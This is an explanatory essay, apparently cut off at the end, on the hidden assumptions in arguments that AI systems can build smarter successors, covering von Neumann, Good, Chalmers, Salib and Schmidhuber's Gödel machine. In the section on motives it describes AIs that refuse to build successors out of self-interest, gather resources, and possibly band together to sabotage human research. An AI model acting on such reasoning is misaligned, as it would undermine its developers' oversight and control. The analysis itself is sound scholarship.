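# Hidden conditions in formal arguments that smarter systems can build smarter successors

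## The claim and the conditions it may need

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each improvement to a system also raises its ability to make further improvements. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed it since the first electronic computers, mostly through the argument that a system good enough at designing intelligent systems will design a better one, which will design one better still, until the result is far more intelligent than any human. Other writers have argued that such a chain must stop or produce smaller and smaller improvements. In all these arguments, a successor is a system that another system builds, or that a system becomes by rewriting its own code.

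Arguments on both sides tend to rest on hidden conditions. A hidden condition is something an argument needs for its conclusion to follow, but that its author doesn't state or mentions only in passing. For example, "the faster runner will win" depends on nobody getting a head start.

For decades the subject was purely theoretical, but language models now revise their own answers, train on data they generated and rewrite the software around them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collects 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, 74% of them from 2026. Nearly all of this work is what the paper calls bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external standard. The paper distinguishes this from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard.

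### Von Neumann's critical size

The mathematician John von Neumann gave an early version of the claim in lectures in Illinois in December 1949. He began with two observations that seem to contradict each other. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and apparently it has to be, because a machine that builds another must contain a full description of the other machine and rules for building it. Complexity should therefore drop with each generation. But simple organisms have had descendants far more complicated than themselves.

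His solution was a design on paper. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, describes its three units. A building unit constructs whatever machine a coded tape describes. A copying unit duplicates tapes. A control unit runs the other two in turn, then attaches the copied tape to the new machine and releases it. If the tape describes all three units, the machine builds a complete copy of itself with its own tape. This avoids an infinite regress of descriptions inside descriptions because the machine uses the tape in two ways, as instructions to follow and as an object to copy without interpreting it.

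Suppose the tape also describes another device, D. A machine without D then builds a copy of itself that has one. The offspring is more complicated than the parent, and a random change in the part of the tape that describes D will pass to later generations.

Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can build only things simpler than themselves. Above that size, the process "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each machine producing others more complex and capable than itself (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2015, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*). Von Neumann guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate.

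The design proves that complexity need not fall, but it doesn't explain where a better tape comes from. In the example, somebody wrote the description of D beforehand, and von Neumann expected most random changes to be fatal. He also assumed an unlimited supply of parts within reach and set aside the need for fuel. *From Idea to Reality* points out that his machine could not repair itself. The one version he worked out in detail, on a grid, needs about 200,000 cells for a single machine and its tape. He used "complexity" loosely to mean the ability to do difficult and involved things, and said nobody yet knew how to measure it. He later listed whether machines can build more and more efficient machines among the main questions of his theory, and noted that "efficient" first needed a clear meaning.

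### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician I. J. Good moved the argument from building machines to designing them. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, using principles he did not try to guess.

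The argument has a gap, because "better machines" has to mean better than the ultraintelligent machine itself, while the definition compares that machine only with people. One possible repair is that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine and it is a better designer than they are, so it can improve on their best work, which is itself. For this to work, a better design must exist, and greater skill must lead to better designs, not just to the same designs sooner. The definition's phrase "any person" leaves another gap, because large teams build computers using decades of shared knowledge, and a machine that outdoes every single engineer might still not outdo the team.

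Good did state one condition, which people often omit when they quote the sentence. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Gizmodo). This condition affects whether people can safely stop inventing, but machines could keep building smarter successors without it.

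### Four claims that writers run together

Yampolskiy sets beside von Neumann and Good a third early author, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1966 that once programs can genuinely improve themselves "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". That is a claim about speed, and nothing in von Neumann's design bears on speed. It helps to keep four claims apart:

1. A system can build a successor better than itself.
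2. The system, or somebody else, can certify the successor, which means to establish, before switching to it, that it is better or can be trusted.
3. The chain of better successors goes on forever.
4. The chain speeds up, because the gains grow or because they come at shorter intervals.

None of these implies the next. For example, suppose a program that plays a board game without draws writes a replacement that would beat it in 60% of games in the long run. There is time for only ten trial games, and the replacement wins six. The better successor exists, but the trial is too weak to certify it, because a replacement of equal strength would win six or more games about 38% of the time.

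With time for ten thousand games, the program could certify every replacement that is clearly stronger, but the chain might still stop. Yampolskiy illustrates this with a program that makes other programs run faster. When a programmer applies it to its own code, the first pass might bring a gain of 20% and the next 3%. Anyone can certify these improvements by timing the program, but after a few more rounds there is nothing left to gain.

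A chain can also go on forever without speeding up. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers a system that spends an amount *w* of mental work on improving itself and gets a return of only log(*w*). Reinvesting the return gives log(*w* + log(*w*)), then log(*w* + log(*w* + log(*w*))), and so on. With *w* = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first value is about 6.908. The second is about 0.007 larger than the first, and the third is about 0.000007 larger than the second. The value keeps rising forever but never reaches 6.915.

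Yudkowsky uses *k*, a number from nuclear physics, for the return on each round of reinvestment. If *k* is below 1, the process fizzles. If it is slightly above 1, the process grows steadily, roughly as the world economy has done, and if it is far above 1, the process explodes. The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. In the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes, because the reaction needed the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge late to keep going. If *k* had been 1.0006 without those late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, two AIs could have equal returns per round but improve at very different speeds if one has to wait for a new chip factory before each improvement and the other only has to rewrite its code.

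The later claims do not depend on all the earlier ones, either. Evolution has produced more complicated organisms over billions of years without any organism certifying its offspring. A chain can also speed up for ten generations and then stop improving.

### Kinds of condition, and how to test them

An argument needs a condition to get from one claim to another. A well-known example is philosopher David Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the premise that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The four kinds of condition in this field concern the measure of intelligence, the environment, verification and resources.

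Calling a successor "better" requires a measure. Yampolskiy notes that a general-purpose system can gain in one field and lose in another, which makes it hard to say whether the new version is an improvement. Even with a single agreed score, whether the chain speeds up depends on the scale. Successors that score 100, 120 and 144 improve by a growing number of points but by a constant 20 percent.

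The environment matters because a system is good or bad at a particular task in a particular place. Von Neumann thought it meaningless to call an automaton good or bad without naming the environment it operates in, and his own machine could not build anything in a place without loose parts.

Verification means checking whether a change is an improvement. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as getting better according to some evaluator, such as a proof checker, a set of software tests or another model acting as judge. They observe that systems have improved themselves most where the evaluator is most reliable. They rank formal proof checkers as the most reliable evaluators and a system's unaided opinion of its own work as the least.

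Resources include computing power, energy, data and time. Yampolskiy does not count a system as recursively self-improving if it only acquires more memory, because it has not become better at improving itself. Even a system that gets better at improving itself may need more memory for each further step.

It also matters how one could find out whether a condition holds. A condition is checkable if observation or experiment on real systems could show that it holds or fails. For example, one can check whether a kettle boils a litre of water within three minutes by timing it. A condition is provable if it follows from definitions and axioms. For example, at least two people in any group of 367 share a birthday, because there are only 366 possible birthdays. An idealisation is a condition that no real thing meets exactly but that makes the reasoning manageable. A road map, for example, shows towns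 as dots, which is fine for planning a drive between towns but useless for finding a street. When an argument relies on an idealisation, one has to ask whether the conclusion survives if the condition holds only roughly.

Von Neumann's argument contains a condition that can be proved, one that is an idealisation and one that could be checked. He could prove that his three units reproduce. The unlimited supply of parts is an idealisation. The threshold of some millions of parts could be checked if someone first defined what counts as a part and how to measure complexity. His proof is about a machine on paper, so someone would also have to check whether a real machine is similar enough for the proof to apply.

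### The logic behind the proof-based arguments

Some of the arguments concern systems that accept a successor only after a proof, and following them requires a few terms from logic. A formal theory consists of axioms, which are its starting statements, and rules for deriving further statements from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that an algorithm be able to decide whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and a theorem is a statement that has a proof.

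We can prove that 1 + 1 = 2 from two axioms about addition. The first is that adding 0 to a number changes nothing. The second is that adding the number after *y* to *x* gives the number after *x* + *y*. Since 1 is the number after 0, 1 + 1 is the number after 1 + 0. By the first axiom, 1 + 0 is 1, so 1 + 1 is the number after 1, which is 2. A computer can check each step without understanding what numbers are.

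A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so its proofs are worthless as evidence. A theory is sound if all its theorems are true. Soundness is the stronger property, because a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods.

Kurt Gödel proved in his second incompleteness theorem that no consistent formal theory containing a certain modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The theorem only concerns proof inside the theory itself. For many theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, mathematicians can show consistency by other conclusive arguments. A stronger theory can also prove a theory's consistency. For example, adding the axiom "T is consistent" to a theory T gives a theory that proves T's consistency in one line but cannot prove its own. Adding a further axiom for that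 theory's consistency gives a third theory with the same limitation, and so on. If T is consistent, adding the opposite axiom, "T is inconsistent", gives a theory that is consistent but not sound, because the new axiom is false but, by Gödel's theorem, leads to no contradiction. Löb's theorem, which is closely related to Gödel's, causes the difficulty for a machine that must prove its successor trustworthy.

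These theories form a ladder, and its rungs can be labeled with ordinals, which are numbers that continue past the counting numbers. The ordinals begin with 0, 1, 2, 3 and all the other counting numbers. After all of these comes ω (omega), then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2, and much later ω². The ordinals increase forever, but any sequence of ordinals in which each is smaller than the one before ends after finitely many steps. Fractions, by contrast, can keep decreasing forever, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

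Evans and Hamkins (2013), in *Transfinite game values in infinite chess*, explain this with a game in which Black counts down from an ordinal while White looks on, and White wins when Black reaches 0. From ω, Black must first move to a finite number, because nothing else lies below ω. That number can be as large as Black likes, but only a finite countdown remains after it. From ω·3, Black makes three such choices, and in their example picks 547, then 2,013 once those moves are used up, and finally 10^(2^(100!)). They also construct a chess position of value ω on an infinite board. White can force checkmate, but Black decides how long it takes by choosing how far up the board to move a rook.

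If every system in a chain has an ordinal, and each successor's ordinal is smaller than its predecessor's, the chain must end. This need not set a limit on its length in advance. A chain that starts at ω can run for a billion generations if the second system's ordinal is a billion.

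## Chalmers's argument from proportional gains

David Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise they rejected. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs as follows:

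1. AI will exist before long, unless a defeater intervenes.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon, unless a defeater intervenes.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon, unless a defeater intervenes.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, unless a defeater intervenes.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban on research, and a lack of interest. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow because, if anything that prevents AI++ counted as a defeater, the argument would conclude only that AI++ will come unless something prevents it. He admits that the border is blurred. A shortage of energy could count as a defeater or as a sign that the system never had the ability.

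For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it faster. This premise is less contentious than it was in 2010. Conitzer (2026) observes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't do soon.

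### Extendible methods

The second premise depends on the idea of an extendible method, a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't extendible. It creates human-level intelligence, but people can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a particular brain, has a similar limit, because once the simulation behaves like the original, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent.

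Chalmers expects other methods to be extendible. Programmers can nearly always improve a program, and they can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. If brain emulation came first, emulated researchers on fast hardware could help find an extendible method.

By definition, an extendible method leads from AI to something more intelligent, so the only open question is whether AI will come from such a method. The definitions of the levels leave a smaller gap, because AI need only match an average person while AI+ must surpass the most intelligent one. The extension therefore has to cover the whole range of human ability above the average.

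The method only has to be extendible enough to get from AI to AI+. Chalmers made this point in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), in answer to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had objected that no method is extendible forever. Once AI+ exists, Chalmers expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods.

### From one generation to the next

The third premise contains the intelligence explosion. Chalmers uses AI₁ for the first AI+ and AI₀ for its creator, whether human or machine. The difference in intelligence between them is δ, and one system counts as significantly more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. AI₂ is a system that AI₁ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AI₁, AI₃ is a system that AI₂ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AI₂, and so on.

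Chalmers then uses mathematical induction, which proves a claim for every counting number by proving it for the first and showing that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. AI₁ is the first case, and the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in design ability, justifies the step from each case to the next.

Suppose that AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than AI₀. By the thesis, the best system AI₁ can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best system AI₀ can design. AI₀ designed AI₁, so AI₁ can design a system, AI₂, that is at least 10% more intelligent than AI₁. The same reasoning leads from AI₂ to AI₃. Each system will use its ability unless a defeater intervenes. Chalmers uses 100 times human intelligence as an illustrative threshold for AI++. A chain that starts at the human level and gains 10% per generation reaches that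 threshold in 49 generations.

The argument so far doesn't determine how long the 49 generations take. Chalmers addresses this with an argument that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that designing the next machine always takes two years of the designer's own working time, and that each machine runs twice as fast as its predecessor. The first design then takes two calendar years, the next takes one year, then six months, three months and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... adds up to 4, an infinite number of generations fit into four years. Chalmers supposes that each machine is also 10% more intelligent than the last, so intelligence and speed both pass every finite level within those four years.

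Chalmers also describes a series with shrinking gains, in which a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table shows both series on Solomonoff's timetable, starting from an intelligence of 100.

| Generations completed | Years elapsed | Intelligence if every gain is 10% | Intelligence if each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|---|
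| 1 | 2 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 3 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 3.875 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 3.996 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 49 | just under 4 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

If the gains halve at each step, every successor is more intelligent than its creator and the chain never ends, but intelligence stays less than 22% above its starting level. Good's claim that each machine could design a better one is then true at every step without leading to an intelligence explosion.

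The proportionality thesis fails here because AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than AI₀, but the best system AI₁ can design is only 5% better than the best AI₀ can design. With δ at 10%, that system doesn't qualify as AI₂, because it is less than 10% more intelligent than AI₁.

McDermott objected that a series of shrinking increases can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that the argument already excludes this case, since each system must by definition be ahead of the last by at least δ. His reply is logically correct, but the definition doesn't guarantee that such systems exist. McDermott's doubt then applies to the premise that every AIₙ will have a successor that qualifies, rather than to the validity of the induction. Chalmers accepts that one can question that premise.

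*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses two cases to show that growth becomes infinite by a fixed date because generation times shrink fast enough, not because gains are large. In the first case, the times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each generation multiplies capability by 2^*A*, where *A* is its current level. Capability grows very quickly, but the times add up to infinity, so only finitely many generations finish before any given date and capability is still finite on that date. In the second case, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n*^1.01 and adds 1/*n* to capability. If the first generation takes a year, all of them together take about 101 years. The gains get smaller but still add up to infinity, so capability becomes infinite within that time.

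No real process could follow such a timetable. In Chalmers's four-year example, the 49th design would take about 0.2 microseconds, a time in which light travels less than 70 meters. Chalmers grants that physics rules out the infinite version and claims only that speed and intelligence might far exceed the human level in a fairly short time.

### The case for proportionality

Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis the argument's most crucial assumption and says that denying it is perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. The computer scientist Toby Walsh does so in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He argues that AI researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, after which progress slows, so a system could improve itself infinitely often and still stay below a fixed bound. The philosopher David Thorstad also argues against the assumption of steady growth in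 *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says the difference in their design ability is relatively small, but Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. A 10% gain in intelligence might therefore lead to a gain of much more than 10% in the next generation.

The Turing example is weak evidence for the thesis. Turing's computer was not more intelligent than Turing, so the example doesn't show an intelligent system designing a more intelligent one. It also compares two people working on much the same problem, whereas each system in the chain has to improve on a more advanced design than its predecessor did. The thesis therefore requires ability to grow at least as fast as the difficulty of improving the design.

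The same weakness is easier to see in a parody that an audience member at Berkeley suggested to Chalmers. In it, a "superteacher", better at teaching than any existing teacher, trains even better teachers, who train better ones still, until there is a teaching explosion. Chalmers answers that a teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain may bring diminishing returns. He adds that a defender of the intelligence explosion can reply that designing AI is different. It may well be, since a designer can replace the whole machine, while a teacher has to work with the pupil's brain. But the defender has to show this with facts about machine design, because Good's sentence has the same form in both cases.

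Chalmers says the thesis need only hold for some class of systems whose members can always build significantly better members of the same class, for as many generations as AI++ requires. One could test this version generation by generation, by measuring the intelligence of each system and of the best system it can design. Both are hard to measure, but the best possible design is harder, because the successor a system actually builds gives only a lower bound. Even a run of good results wouldn't show that the next generation will continue it.

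None of the commentators in 2012 discussed the thesis. Chalmers called this a mild disappointment. He wrote that the success of his arguments may largely depend on the thesis and on what he called the structure of intelligence space, meaning which designs are possible and how one can get from one to another.

### The other conditions

Apart from proportionality, the argument assumes that intelligence can be measured, that a path exists through the possible designs, that any physical ceiling leaves room for improvement, and that there is a motive to build successors.

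Chalmers assumes that every system's intelligence can be measured by a single number, and notes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another. Suppose that humans score 2 and successive machines score 4, 8, 16 and so on. The seventh machine scores 256, more than 100 times the human score, and counts as AI++. If we replace each score with its logarithm to base 2, humans score 1 and the same machines score 2, 3, 4 and so on. The seventh then scores only 8, and it takes 99 machines to reach 100 times the human level. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to scales that agree well enough with our intuitive sense of intelligence, so deciding when a machine is far beyond us still depends on intuition.

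Chalmers also offers a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires a self-amplifying capacity G, meaning that increases in G bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with G. It also requires a capacity H that people care about and that rises, perhaps much more slowly, as G rises. G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. This version is easier to check because one can test people and machines on programming without settling what intelligence is. It still assumes proportionality, now for G instead of intelligence, and it adds the assumption that G and H are correlated, which Chalmers finds more plausible when H is scientific ability than when H is happiness.

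Designers who only make small improvements could get stuck at a local maximum, a design that no small change can improve even though better designs exist. Chalmers thinks this unlikely, because designs can vary in an enormous number of ways and none of those small variations could be an improvement. Designers can also jump to a promising design that is more than a small change away. Both points make it more likely that a path to better designs exists, but neither shows how long a system would take to find it. To make such a jump, a designer must also be able to tell that the new design is good before building it.

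The laws of physics probably limit intelligence somewhere, but Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near that limit. The logician Selmer Bringsjord objected that AI++ would have to belong to a more powerful class of computing machine than any ordinary computer, and that ordinary computers can't create such machines. Chalmers replied that the range of intelligence from mice to Einstein fits within the ordinary class, and that nothing suggests humans are close to the top of it. The reply works because the argument needs only enough room for a few dozen generations of smarter systems below the limit.

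Chalmers has a fallback argument in case humans are near the limit of intelligence. He says a being that did in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project did in five years would still be many levels beyond us. But he had stipulated that speed alone doesn't count as intelligence, so the fallback supports something that resembles AI++ in its effects, not AI++ itself.

### Whether a system would build its successor

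Chalmers thinks the most likely defeater is a lack of motive to build the next system, or a motive not to. People might decide not to build AI+, or an AI+ might be intelligent enough to realize that a successor would be against its interests. Most writers on AI risk instead expect AIs to be motivated to improve themselves. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* gives the usual argument that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal.

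The economist Joshua Gans modeled an exception in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In his model, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips can become more powerful only by creating other AIs to gather power for it. It has the same problem controlling them that humans have controlling it, and it may not create them because they could take the resources it needs for paperclips.

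The legal scholar Peter Salib develops the fullest version of this argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would behave. He starts from the usual reasons for thinking that advanced AI endangers humans. A highly capable system can have any goal, almost any goal gives it reason to protect itself and gather resources, and nobody knows how to align it, that is, make its goals match its makers' goals. Salib argues that these reasons apply equally when the maker is an AI.

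An AI can copy its own objective into its successor, but Salib gives two reasons why this often fails to make the successor serve the AI's goals. First, if the objective rewards a system only for paperclips that it makes itself, a more capable copy is a competitor for metal. Second, training may leave a system with a goal that differs from the objective. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in an environment with fewer keys than chests. When they put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key, although half were now useless. Similarly, a paperclip machine might come to value bending metal for its own sake, while a successor with the same objective might come to value casting metal and divert resources to that. The same thing could happen if the machine rewrote itself.

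Whether a system refuses therefore depends on the order in which three abilities appear: improving itself, recognizing the danger and aligning its successor. Salib thinks recognizing the danger is the easiest, since ordinary moviegoers can do it, and alignment the hardest. If so, the first systems able to improve themselves would recognize the danger but be unable to align a successor, so they would refuse. Salib predicts that progress will plateau for a time at roughly the human level, at least if the decision is left to the AIs.

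However, a system's reason not to build a successor may be weaker than its reasons to build one. Suppose a system expects to make 10 million paperclips if it stays as it is. A successor would make 100 million if it shares the system's goal and none if it doesn't. On average, building the successor is better whenever the chance of a shared goal is above 10%. Refusing also may not preserve the status quo. Salib notes that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones, so a system that refuses may be replaced anyway by a successor whose goals it had no part in shaping. He suggests that AIs could band together and sabotage human research, but the few systems capable of this would have to agree among themselves and succeed against the laboratories.

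Systems could also improve in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that the first systems able to compete with human researchers might build a successor that is only slightly more capable and can still be trusted. But smaller steps require more generations. Reaching 100 times the starting level takes 49 generations with gains of 10% and 463 with gains of 1%. If each 10% step has a 99% chance of preserving the system's goals, independently of the others, all 49 succeed with a probability of about 61%. For the 1% steps to do better, each must have more than about a 99.9% chance of preserving the goals, which is roughly a tenth of the risk per step.

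Salib concedes that faster hardware is a safer kind of improvement, although he thinks a very large increase in speed could itself change a system's goals. A cautious system might therefore accept a speed explosion but refuse an intelligence explosion.

The motive to build a successor doesn't have to come from the system, because a person can ask it to build one. Conitzer, a computer scientist, asked an AI in a single prompt to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The AI did so without further help, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated many of them, with some success. The new model was far weaker than the AI and posed no threat to it, so the trial doesn't show what a system would do if the successor were stronger.

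People are asking for much more than that. Conitzer lists several companies devoted to recursive self-improvement, including one named Recursive. Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wrote that AI systems may soon be able to build more capable successors without human involvement (Axios, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). Conitzer also describes a view of the race between developers as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which all would be better off if nobody started the process but each is better off starting it. Some of the people he spoke to rejected that description. Salib accepts that human developers may continue regardless of what their systems would choose.

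Chalmers considers the reply that a single AI+ would be enough if it greatly valued creating more intelligent successors. He thinks this may be right if that system comes first, but that earlier systems with other goals might be able to stop a later one. Even Salib's cautious system would have reason to wait only until it could align a more intelligent successor with its own goals, so the length of the delay depends on how hard it is to certify a successor.

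## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after proof

The strictest way to certify a successor is to prove, before switching to it, that it will do better. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after it finds a formal proof that the rewrite will raise its utility. Utility is a number that measures how well the machine meets its goal, such as its expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime. The machine is named after Gödel because it refers to itself, like the statements in his theorems.

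The design addresses certification only. It doesn't guarantee that a better successor exists or that the machine will find one.

### How the machine changes itself

The original program divides its time between a policy and a proof searcher. The policy reads inputs from the environment, such as camera images, and produces outputs, such as commands to a robot's motors. Any existing problem-solving program can serve as the first policy. The proof searcher runs proof techniques, which is Schmidhuber's term for short programs that write proofs.

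A proof technique builds its proof one line at a time. It can add an axiom or apply a rule of logic to two earlier theorems. It can also record part of the machine's current memory as a theorem, for example that bits 6 to 9 are 1001 at cycle 7,775,555. This is useful because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn what it does. The searcher stops any technique that tries to use a rule where it doesn't apply, so no invalid step gets into the proof.

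Two variables connect the proof to action. *Switchprog* holds a candidate rewrite, which is itself a program. *Switchbit* is a single bit that starts at 0. A change happens as follows:

1. A proof technique stores a candidate rewrite in *switchprog* and tries to prove the target theorem, the statement that making the change gives higher utility than not making it.
2. The technique calls a routine named *check*, which looks at the last line of the proof. If that line isn't a target theorem, the search goes on.
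3. If it is, *check* compares the clock with the moment that the theorem refers to. Proving takes time, and if too little remains, *check* does nothing.
4. Otherwise *check* sets *switchbit* to 1, waits for the moment to pass and hands control to *switchprog*.
5. *Switchprog* rewrites the machine. It can replace everything except what only the hardware or the environment can set, such as the clock and the inputs.

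A rewrite can be as small as a new division of time between the policy and the searcher. It can also replace the utility function, but only if the change raises utility as measured by the old function. Schmidhuber uses this rule to answer the worry that the machine might adopt a bogus utility function with huge rewards. The machine might also build itself new hardware. A machine with a 100-year lifetime could spend the first 10 years building a faster computer, earning no reward, and still come out ahead if it then earned reward more than about 11% faster than before. In an environment where the best strategy is to press one button forever, the machine may delete its proof searcher, which ends the chain of successors.

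### What the axioms presuppose

Every proof starts from axioms that the designer writes into the original program. They fall into six groups.

| Axioms | What they describe | What they presuppose |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How the machine's memory changes from one cycle to the next | The real chip behaves as described |
| Reward | The cost of each operation, and which inputs count as reward or punishment | The designer can say in advance which inputs are good |
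| Environment | How inputs may depend on the machine's outputs | The real environment is one of those the axioms allow |
| Uncertainty | Arithmetic, probability theory and the handling of strings of symbols | This mathematics is consistent and suits the machine's kind of ignorance |
| Initial state | The contents of memory at the start, including the program | The description matches the code that actually runs |
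| Utility | The quantity to maximize, such as expected future reward | A formula can capture the goal |

The initial-state axioms require the program to contain a full description of itself. This is possible without harmful circularity because a program can include instructions for printing its own code. Von Neumann's machine could reproduce its own tape for much the same reason.

An engineer can check the hardware axioms by testing the chip, but no test can show that a chip will never make an error. Schmidhuber suggests adding the probability of errors to the axioms. The machine's theorems are then true only with some probability.

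The environment axioms are the most demanding group. They can describe a completely predictable world or leave much of it open. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a robot that needs at least a liter of gasoline an hour searches a partly unknown environment for hidden depots. The designer doesn't know how the environment will react to the robot, but assumes that reactions requiring a lot of computation are unlikely. This assumption is enough for near-optimal predictions. Without some such assumption, the robot could prove nothing about where to find gasoline.

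### The target theorem

In symbols, the target theorem is:

*u*[*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (*switchbit*(*t*₁) = 1), *Env*(*t*₁)] > *u*[*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (*switchbit*(*t*₁) = 0), *Env*(*t*₁)]

Here *u* is utility, *t*₁ is a time, *s*(*t*₁) is the machine's state at that time and *Env*(*t*₁) is the state of the environment. The sign ⊕ means that we set *switchbit* to the value shown and leave the rest of the machine's state unchanged. The formula means that the machine can expect higher utility if *switchbit* is 1 at *t*₁ than if it is 0.

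Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, in which the machine makes a change once it has proved that the change does no harm. In either version, the machine has to prove the inequality but doesn't have to calculate the utility on either side.

His example is a rewrite that makes a subroutine of the proof searcher twice as fast. Suppose the machine has a trillion cycles left and the subroutine would use 200 billion of them. Doubling its speed frees 100 billion cycles, and installing the new code takes one million. Suppose also that the rewrite gives the freed cycles to the policy, which earns one unit of reward per million cycles. The change gains 100,000 units and loses at most one, so it is worth making whatever the machine's total reward turns out to be.

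A proof of this must show that the new subroutine gives the same results as the old one, that it takes half as many cycles, and that extra cycles bring extra reward. The first two are facts about code, but the third depends on the environment. The third is harder to prove if the proof searcher uses the freed cycles. A faster search raises utility only if it leads to a useful rewrite that the machine would otherwise have found later or not at all, so the machine has to prove something about proofs it hasn't found yet. If there is nothing left to find, the extra speed doesn't raise utility, and the target theorem is false because it requires a strict increase.

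The comparison also depends on what the machine would do if it left *switchbit* at 0. Switching gains nearly 100,000 units if the machine would otherwise never speed up the subroutine. If it would find the same rewrite again a billion cycles later, switching now gains only 100 units, the benefit from those billion cycles.

### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem states that any change the machine makes after proving a target theorem has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce a different one. The result covers any formally expressible utility function and assumes that the axioms are consistent. It addresses the concern that the machine might accept a small gain and miss a larger one, since the target theorem seems to compare a rewrite only with no rewrite.

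The proof is short. If *switchbit* stays at 0, the machine keeps searching, so the utility of leaving it at 0 already includes the value of every rewrite the machine might find later. If waiting were at least as good as switching, the target theorem would be false and a consistent theory would not have proved it, so switching is better.

Utility counts everything that happens in the rest of the machine's life, including the rewrites that the new version will make. The machine therefore accepts its first change only if it has proved that the change is good with all its consequences, so a single proof has to cover an entire line of successors.

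The theorem that a rewrite is "globally optimal" compares it only with what this particular searcher would otherwise achieve, not with every possible rewrite. Suppose a machine will earn 100 units if it never changes. Rewrite A would raise this to 110 but delete the proof searcher. Rewrite B would raise it to 1,000. If the searcher would find B tomorrow, waiting is worth nearly 1,000, so the target theorem for A is false and a machine with reliable proofs won't adopt A. If the searcher would need a million years to find B and the machine has only a century, waiting is worth 100 and A counts as globally optimal.

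If a searcher would never find anything else, every improvement it does find is globally optimal, so a worse searcher makes optimality easier to achieve. Schmidhuber acknowledges that a change is best only relative to the machine's resources and initial search strategy. The theorem does protect against taking a small gain just before the same search would have found a big one, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine's successors will be good by any outside standard.

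### Why consistency is not enough

One step in the proof of the theorem is that if the target theorem is false, a consistent theory would not have proved it. Consistency doesn't always justify this step, because a consistent theory can prove a false statement if it doesn't also prove that statement's negation.

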